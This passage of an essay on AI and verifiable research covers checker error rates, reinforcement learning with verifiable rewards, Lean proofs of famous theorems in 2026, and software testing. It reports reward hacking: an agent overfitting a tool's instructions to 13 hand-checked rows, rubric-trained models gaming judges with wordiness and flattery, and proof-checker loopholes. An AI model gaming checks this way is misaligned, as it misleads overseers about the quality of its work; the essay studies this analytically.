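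Without a good checker, most of this advantage disappears. Iyengar examined up to 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right for 98 percent of the problems, but choosing the most common answer solved only about 43 percent. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had found many such problems, where the model reaches the right answer but too rarely for it to be the most common one. Better selection methods may not help much. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), 16 attempts included the right answer for 79 percent of the problems that the model had missed when it always took the most likely next word. One selection method recovered only about an eighth of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection.

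The formula is also too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average, so the formula would predict 96 percent success within ten attempts. The true figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model would have helped little, as it tended to fail on the same problems. Unsolved research problems are likely to resemble those 44. Nobody could have factored RSA-896 by guessing, even with a perfect checker, because there are more than 10^132 primes with 135 digits and only two of them divide it. Weis relied on algorithms that mathematicians had spent decades improving.

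### How far to trust a result that passes

Suppose that a checker accepts every good candidate and also passes a share *f* of the bad ones. With *p* at 1 percent, 10,000 candidates include 100 good ones and 9,900 bad ones. If *f* is 5 percent, 495 bad candidates pass, so only 100 of the 595 accepted results are right, or 17 percent. In general, the share of accepted results that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

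| Good candidates (*p*) | Bad candidates that pass (*f*) | Accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |

The checker is the same in the last two rows, but good candidates are a hundred times rarer in the last one. Harder problems therefore need better checkers. For nine in ten accepted results to be right, *f* must be about a ninth of *p*. When one candidate in 10,000 is good, the checker can pass only about one in every 90,000 bad candidates.

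More attempts do not solve this. Let *s* be the share of all candidates that pass, good or bad, which is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If a system submits one accepted candidate at random, Iyengar's formula gives its chance of being right after N attempts as

(*p*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^N)

As N grows, this approaches *p*/*s*, the share in the table, and never exceeds it. With *p* at 1 percent and *f* at 5 percent, 300 attempts include a correct answer 95 percent of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 17 percent of the time. When Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from using a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models.

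A better model is right more often (a higher *p*), but the results for GPT-4o suggest that more of its mistakes can also pass the check (a higher *f*). On easy programs the rise in *p* outweighs the rise in *f*, and Stroebl's group found that the programs that passed were more often right when a stronger model had written them. On problems that even a strong model can barely solve, *p* is small. If the model were right 1 percent of the time and 31 percent of its mistakes passed, about 3 percent of the accepted results would be right.

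Repeating a check helps if the errors are independent. Two independent checks that each pass 5 percent of bad candidates together pass 0.25 percent, which would raise the 17 percent in the table to 80 percent. But model judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51 to 53 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and the same change cut that share by a quarter.

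### Training on results that a program can check

A checker can also improve the model itself. Training a model by imitation requires someone to write out good solutions, but reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, so developers can check the result without supplying the steps (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). When a program rather than a person or another model decides the score, researchers call it a verifiable reward. The program may run tests on code, compare a final answer with the known one, or check who won a game. Simon Willison (2025) quotes a year-end review in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the major new stage of training in 2025.

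Training takes so many attempts that the reward has to be automatic. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models for 200 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million solutions in all. A teacher grading one per minute would need more than 13 working years. Testing electrolytes would take far longer, because each one would need six weeks of charging and discharging.

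According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), these rewards contain less random error than people's ratings, but successes may be rare, and most checkers measure only a narrow part of quality. Rarity matters because the method Cheng's group used compares the 16 solutions with one another, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all of them fail. When *p* is 1 percent, all 16 fail 85 percent of the time. Training therefore works best on problems that the model already solves sometimes.

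### Results that build on one another

A check after each step also keeps one mistake from spoiling everything that follows, as the arithmetic of 100-step tasks showed. In research, a step may be a whole project, because the next project can assume any result that was accepted. If ten results depend on one another and each has a 91 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 39 percent.

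The check has to cover everything that one version of a system passes on to the next. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a security hole to another program. When it compiles its own source code, it also inserts the malicious code into the new version of itself. The attacker can then delete that code from the source, and anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong. Chlipala, who retells the story, recommends a proof like CakeML's, which carries over from each version of a compiler to the next.

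### Reward hacking

The formula for success in N attempts also applies to mistakes. If one bad candidate in 1,000 can pass a checker, 3,000 bad candidates have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that passes. A longer search therefore finds more good results but also more bad ones that pass. Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever scored well. A model that happens to exploit a flaw in the checker will do so more often, so *f* rises during training and reward hacking can occur without any intention to cheat.

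*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls incorrect results that pass verification the only failure mode of automatic rewards, though it is a broad one. Declan Kramper encountered it when he had an agent improve a tool that extracts data from suppliers' documents. The agent could change only the instructions to the language model, and it soon scored 100 percent on the 13 rows of data that Kramper had checked by hand, by filling the instructions with examples that closely resembled those rows. Earlier, average accuracy had risen from 76 to 81 percent while results for one supplier got worse, which Kramper noticed because he looked at each supplier separately.

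Kramper then let the agent change more of the program, settled unclear cases in a 20-minute call with an expert, and set a separate target for each supplier. Accuracy reached 97 percent, and the tool worked in real use, though he had not yet tried it on a second project.

Overfitting to a check is harmless when passing the check is the entire goal. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by guessing and checking. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Mathematicians don't need the answer to work for other shapes, so a solution that fits only this problem is fine. Overfitting can do harm when the check covers only a sample of the cases people care about. Kramper's 13 rows were a sample of the documents he cared about, and most benchmarks in science are samples too.

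### The verifier's law

Wei turned these observations into what he calls the verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
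- The check can rank solutions as better or worse.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. Factoring shows why the last one matters. It has the other four, but a near miss fails as completely as any other wrong guess, so it gives no hint of where to look next. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that ordinary computers still can't factor RSA-2048, the size in common use, even though an answer is easy to check. The law gives no way to tell in advance which problems are solvable, so it is better as a guide to where training will work than as a forecast of discoveries.

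In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy reaches a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computing. He argues that ordinary software automated tasks people could specify, such as bookkeeping, while neural networks automate tasks people can verify. For this to work, a model must be able to start again after a failure, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each. Progress is therefore uneven, or "jagged", across tasks. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, repeats a later example in which models that excel at code and mathematics give foolish advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

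Chlipala proposes formal verification as the fitness test in an artificial version of evolution. Natural selection may take an animal's whole lifetime to evaluate it, and even then tests it in only some of the situations it could have met. A proof covers every situation its specification describes, and a computer can check it before anyone uses the program. He and his colleagues combined evolutionary search with formal verification in CryptOpt, which makes small changes to cryptographic code, times each variant on a real processor and keeps the fastest. A checker that is itself proved correct then confirms that the winner computes the same function as the original. Timing lets the search rank programs, which a proof alone could not do, and the proof rules out fast programs that give wrong answers.

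### Does the skill carry over?

Most research questions lack several of Wei's properties. For tasks that nobody can check automatically, Karpathy thinks developers must rely on imitation or on the "neural net magic of generalization". If that generalization is strong, a model trained on mathematics and code could also do good science in other fields.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a small model on several kinds of puzzle and improved its performance on related puzzles that it had not practised. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested models on tasks unlike their training. Models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement generalised well to other subjects, while those that had learned it by imitation often lost skills they already had. By the end of the year, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) had also found that reinforcement learning preserves other skills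 better, but it found only limited gains outside mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. They also compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, although about one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in the samples taken before training. The trained model was often more accurate on its first attempt but solved fewer problems than the original when each had 1,024 attempts. That could be a bad trade-off for research, where one unusual idea may be worth more than many competent ones.

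In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions. They gave copies of a small model 5,000 prompts each, either mathematics problems with an automatic check or open-ended requests. A reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, scored the answers to the open-ended requests.

| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate in open-ended conversation |
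|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but only about half as much as direct training. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, did no better, with a win rate of 30.3 percent. Open-ended training improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. This counts against the strong form of the verifier's law, because an unverifiable reward produced most of the gain on a task whose answers anyone can check. Training with the automatic check still gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems, which are more like research.

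All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and none of the experiments measured research taste. Larger models with more varied training may transfer more skill between fields. But finding out whether skill at mathematics has made a model better at chemistry still requires a way to judge its chemistry.

Some developers therefore try to extend checking to open-ended work by writing a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and asking a language model to judge which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models review the scores. In medicine, with a weak judge, all three reviewers rejected 39 percent of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met early in training and 65 percent later. With a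 stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Training with the stronger judge did not make the answers better overall. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 86 percent of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. As with a formal proof, a judge can check an answer correctly against a specification even when the specification leaves out much of what people want.

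Rubrics and exact checkers tend to fail in different ways. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) associates exact checkers with models exploiting explicit rules, and rubrics with flattery, self-praise and wordiness, which are harder to detect. Developers are trying several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a model cannot rely on any one criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to exact checks and uses a model's judgment for the rest.

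## Mathematics: when a machine can check the whole result

A mathematical proof is text, so a computer can check every line, whereas someone has to build a battery before testing it. If automation goes furthest where checks are easy and reliable, mathematics should be its best case. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and, in one case, for 167 years.

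### How a proof assistant works

People who use a proof assistant write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language that leaves no step to the reader. Most recent AI work uses Lean and builds on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that a community of volunteers has written in it. This Lean proof establishes that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
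    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Lines 1 to 3 state the theorem. Line 1 names it and introduces a and b, two whole numbers from zero up. Line 2 assumes that both are even, meaning that a = 2k and b = 2m for some numbers k and m. Line 3 gives the conclusion, that a + b is also twice some number n. The word `by` starts the proof. Lines 4 and 5 take k and m from the assumptions for use in the proof. Line 6 gives k + m as the required n and leaves the remaining arithmetic, a + b = 2(k + m), to `omega`, a program that handles simple equations. If someone typed k * m instead of k + m, `omega` would fail and Lean would report an error.

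`omega` may contain bugs, and a language model that writes Lean certainly makes mistakes. These errors do little harm, because Lean converts each finished proof into elementary steps and passes them to a program called the kernel, which checks them. A statement in Lean is a type, in the way that "whole number" is the type of 7, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel only has to confirm that every function receives an input of the right type. It is several thousand lines long, short enough for people to inspect closely, and programmers have written independent versions of it.

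Writing a proof in Lean is much harder than checking it. Anthropic explains in its account of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean needs every step, including the obvious ones that proofs for human readers skip, and that people had formalised only a tiny fraction of the centuries of published work those proofs build on.

### What acceptance guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, exactly as someone wrote it. But the statement may not say what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Here are two attempts to express it:

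```lean
∀ N, ∃ p, p > N ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)
∀ N, ∃ p, p > N → Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)
```

The first line correctly states the twin prime conjecture: for every N, there is a p larger than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime. The second line replaces one "and" with an arrow, which means "if … then", and this makes it trivially true. When p is zero, it is never larger than N, so the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it that has nothing to do with primes.

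In a long proof, this danger is smaller than it looks. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems, but a reader who wants to know what it proves needs to check only the last one and the definitions it uses. Even if an intermediate theorem isn't what its author intended, it is still true as written, and so is anything that follows from it. How much people have to read therefore depends on the subject and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

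| Theorem | Lines of Lean | What a reader must check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Whole numbers and powers |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | The zeta function, on complex numbers |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43 million | 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. In Mathlib's version, if the function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Excluding 1 looks odd because the function is normally undefined there. In Lean, however, every function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1. That value is not zero, so the exclusion makes no difference, but a reader has to know Mathlib's definition to see that. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped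 solve the most famous problem in maths*, assigned this kind of comparison between the formal theorem and the intended one to experts.

A second danger is an extra axiom. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean long before anyone could formalise its proof. It did so by adding an axiom called `omitted`, which lets a user skip the proof of any statement. That was a sensible way to write down a theorem precisely, but a "proof" that relied on the axiom would establish nothing. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, and most of Mathlib uses the same three.

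The security company Trail of Bits found a less obvious case in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem. Given a request for a one-byte slice at an enormous position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled program returned the whole text. These two answers contradict each other, and a contradiction proves everything. The kernel had no bug. The proof passed only because it used an option that also relies on Lean's compiler, and this option shows up as a fourth axiom in the list. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days, but an AI system that makes millions of attempts at a theorem could come across another such loophole without looking for it.

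*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof. They were suggested by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The first is whether the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by it, which needs a person who understands the mathematics to answer. Programs can answer the next two, whether the code compiles and whether the theorem it proves is the one in question. The last is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel, and checking the proof with a second kernel helps to answer it.

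### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary English within the time limit, enough for gold. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five, with proofs in Lean (*Data Story · AI × Formal Verification*).

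Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon. By early 2026 AI was solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though sceptics suspected that nobody had tried very hard to solve them or that the literature already contained something similar. Results later that year contradicted that explanation. Patel reports that an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 research papers.

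Formalisation also sped up. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one participant called it "hopeless trying to get humans" to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, and proposed it as a standard challenge for AI. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills some 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Formalising just one part of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years. In early September, Han (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team based mainly at Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in seven months. One team member said the full classification was still a very long way off.

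The company Axiom Math published it less than eight weeks later. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 deviations that needed real attention. The worst was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces it to a 1986 paper by Walter, which relied on a claim that fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom's system worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and proved a new theorem to close the gap. Mathematicians had relied on the flawed argument for 40 years, but the classification itself was correct, which is some evidence that the slower human way of checking works.

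OpenAI released its proof about pure quantum Yang–Mills theory on the same day, 26 October. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force and leaves out matter such as quarks. The proof establishes that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Physicists had calculated with it for decades without knowing this. The result is half of another Millennium Prize problem; the other half, the "mass gap", remained open in late November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) recount in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer had checked the proof, but five outside experts still examined it before accepting it in November. Expert judgment matters more here than for Fermat's theorem, because a quantum field theory is far harder to define than a whole number.

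Two further results concern the limits of computing. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and the table's permanent is ad + bc. For an *n*-by-*n* table, both formulas add up *n*! products, one for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate it in about *n*³ steps. In the late 1970s computer scientists conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a statement they call VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this conjecture on 23 November, both with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, who studies computational complexity, called it, for now, the year's most important result in his field.

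A day later OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two large *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ operations. Researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof that it is exactly 9/4. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. Somebody could in principle test the faster algorithm, which OpenAI had published in October, by running it. But only a proof can establish the lower bound, which says that no algorithm can have a smaller exponent, because it covers every algorithm that anyone might ever write.

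The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He also proved a generalisation to a wider family of functions. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

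### Who did what

The proofs of Fermat's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis divide the work between people and AI in different ways.

| Step | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation: the question | People | People |
| Ideation: the approach | Wiles, Taylor and other mathematicians; Claude planned the details | Alpöge guided the search; Claude made a crucial late suggestion |
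| Implementation | Claude, on a platform that people had designed | Alpöge and Claude |
| Validation | Lean and two external checkers | Lean, a second kernel, and the Lean and Mathlib communities |

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took another year to repair. Claude's task in August 2026 was to write a simplified version of their argument in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people "wrote no mathematics and no Lean" except for the single line that stated the goal. They occasionally suggested which theorem to do next or offered encouragement.

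Dozens of Claude agents did the rest in 11 days. They wrote intermediate theorems, checked one another's wording and then proved the theorems. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another had made a false claim about certain fractions, and the second agent dropped its plan. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

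People contributed more than those few instructions, however. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, helped build. The platform records which theorems depend on which others, so agents can see what to try next and work in parallel. The agents also adapted, with credit, 106 files from two earlier human projects. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same formalisation, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* that we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

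The Riemann proof contained new mathematics. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since his student days. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account of how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. This took months of repeated expert direction. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted this with OpenAI's October release, in which most of 377 results came from a single prompt. Expert guidance is evidently unnecessary for many research problems, but nobody has shown whether Claude would have proved the Riemann hypothesis without it.

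Alpöge released code but no paper, as Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The next day, the Lean community announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and described them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and a second kernel written by other programmers found no errors in any of the 1.5 million definitions and theorems involved.

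The same day that Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a human-written proof. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A draft on paper can gain trust only gradually, as people fail to find problems in it. A German prize for Fermat's Last Theorem opened in 1908 and drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year, and somebody had to find the mistake in each.

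### Questions, definitions and credit

Lean accepts any well-formed definition. Someone could define a "blue" number as a prime whose digits add up to seven and prove theorems about blue numbers, and the kernel would check them just as it checks theorems about groups. Groups are one of the great ideas of mathematics because they are useful in so many areas, but nobody can tell that from the definition.

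Choosing a question has the same difficulty, except when the question serves a larger goal. During the Fermat run, Claude's agents proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 97 percent of them in the final proof. Choosing which theorems to prove was a small-scale version of choosing questions, and the agents could judge each choice by whether the theorem helped them reach the goal. They also had Wiles's argument to follow. A mathematician who picks a whole research problem has no larger goal to judge it against, and may wait decades to learn whether the choice was good.

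Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both points are correct. Patel's example shows how much AI can achieve on questions that people supply, but it doesn't settle Ord's question of whether AI could do without those people. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) writes that the October papers made "barely a dent" in the main problems of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that connects distant parts of mathematics. He argues that even a complete solution of the program would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

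Proof checkers also don't verify attribution. A Lean file can be correct whether its central idea came from the model, a colleague or an obscure 1976 paper. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on. Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in the October papers but said they were atrociously written and poor at attribution, and that some were wrong. A formal check covers only statements that someone has formalised, so an AI-written paper without one needs as much scrutiny as any other.

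### Does understanding have to come first?

On 11 September, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026), AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The medalists accept that AI can do this, but they object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of insight.

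In the past, the medalists argue, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until they reached textbooks and students could learn them. Teachers also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. If machines produce true-or-false answers faster and faster, the answers may arrive without the new ideas, the discussion or the training, and the medalists fear that this mass production "could destroy fertile ground". The argument resembles the one about reward hacking, because solving a famous problem tested understanding only as long as people needed understanding to solve it.

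More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards for understanding have changed before, with numerical methods, computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which no individual could fully absorb. It may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof after it is produced, as it does for some human proofs, and he doesn't regard that as necessarily a defect.

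The Riemann proof is an early test of this reply. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. Within two days, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the argument for the original hypothesis, with help from three AI systems. A shortened formal proof followed on 25 November. The guide is unfinished. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements and proves none of them outright. Nguyen's view looks plausible so far, and the same AI systems that produce unreadable proofs can help people read them, but that depends on somebody doing the work. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, considers mathematical truth safe but sees a threat to the human institutions that mathematicians have built for understanding.

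Those institutions mostly reward whoever proves a theorem first. Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, therefore proposes in *If math is more than proof* that a "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what new proofs have earned. His proposal would give people a reason to do what Nguyen expects of them. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, objects to the "excessive emphasis" on solving open problems automatically and would prefer AI tools that sustain the mathematical community and its role in applications. Avigad (2026), however, finds the responses on mathematicians' blogs generally positive in *The Future of Mathematics*.

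Sahai (2026) goes further in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog. Sahai, a computer scientist who has worked with these systems, says that they produce beautiful new ideas and that all researchers will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up. He wants society to respond by training more mathematicians, who would spend months in groups studying what an AI has found. He imagines an AI proposing a fusion power plant based on principles nobody has conceived of, with proofs that it is safe. "A theorem can only exist within a model", he writes, so people would need to understand the model, the evidence for it and how far it might be wrong before letting anyone build the plant.

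One objection is that AI could assess the model too. Sahai calls this a serious position but says it would leave enormous decisions resting on reasons that no human community understands. Another objection is that AI will make each mathematician more productive, so fewer could do the job. He answers that people need time to understand anything deeply, however good their tools. His case for more mathematicians rests on the value of human control over these enormous decisions and doesn't depend on AI being bad at mathematics. He sees no reason for people to repeat by hand work that a machine does more reliably.

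### How much of the claim mathematics supports

The evidence for implementation and validation is about as strong as it could be. AI systems now write proofs too long for anyone to read, and a small program called a kernel checks them. The kernel accepts almost no wrong proofs, so people can trust a proof it accepts even on a problem where success is very rare.

Ideation is harder to judge, but mathematics supports Socher's claim about finding an approach to a given question more than critics sometimes acknowledge. A system that settles an open problem after a single prompt has found the approach itself, and Calegari and Sahai, mathematicians with quite different outlooks, both credit AI with real ideas. Many of the results combined known methods from distant fields, but plenty of good human research does too.

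People had posed all of the headline problems, some of them generations earlier. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which expects that identifying promising questions and supplying key ideas will remain essential human work. This view already looks doubtful for key ideas, but it fits the evidence on questions. That evidence is weak, because the companies asked their systems to solve famous problems and had no automatic way to score questions. As AI solves the remaining problems, somebody will have to propose new ones, and mathematicians will be able to compare the machines' suggestions with their own.

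## Software: when tests stand in for proof

Programmers rarely prove a program correct, although people often list software beside mathematics as a field where machines can verify results. Such proofs are possible, as Leroy's group showed with CompCert, but programmers run most programs on a number of examples and release them if nothing goes wrong. Software therefore shows how far automation gets when a check is easy to run but incomplete.

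### Ten tests and a proof

A battery charger might have three temperature sensors and act on the middle reading, so that one broken sensor can't mislead it. This Python function should pick the middle reading:

```python
def middle(a, b, c):
    if a < b < c or c < b < a:
        return b
    if b < a < c or c < a < b:
        return a
    return c
```

A careful programmer might try it on 20, 25 and 30 in all six orders. Three more tests put a broken sensor's −999 in each position, with 25 and 26 as the other readings, and a tenth uses 25, 30 and 30, where two sensors agree. The function passes all ten. But if the first two sensors both read 25 and the third breaks, it returns −999. Neither 25 lies strictly between the other two readings, so the function falls through to its last line, and the charger acts on the broken sensor's reading.

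If each reading is a 32-bit number, there are 2^96 possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all. Random tests would probably miss the fault too, because the first two readings match in only about one random input in 4.3 billion, even though neighbouring sensors in a real charger agree very often.

Replacing every `<` with `<=` repairs the function, and a short argument proves the new version correct. The specification requires at least two of the readings to be no higher than the result and at least two to be no lower, which only the middle reading satisfies. If the function returns b, then one of a and c is no higher than b, the other is no lower, and b itself counts toward both pairs. The same reasoning applies if it returns a. If it reaches the last line, neither a nor b lies between the other two, so c must, because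 one of any three numbers always does. These three cases cover all 2^96 inputs.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can find arguments like this by itself. The programmer writes the specification next to the code, and Dafny turns the claim that the code meets the specification into logical formulas for an automatic solver. Longer programs need more help. For a loop, someone usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats, because the solver can't try every number of repetitions.

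### What it took to prove seL4

The best-known program of substantial size to be proved correct is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls memory and decides what each program may access. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C when the group finished the proof in 2009. The proof covers 7,500 of those lines and takes 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 for each line of code covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including kernel design and a lot of new research and tools.

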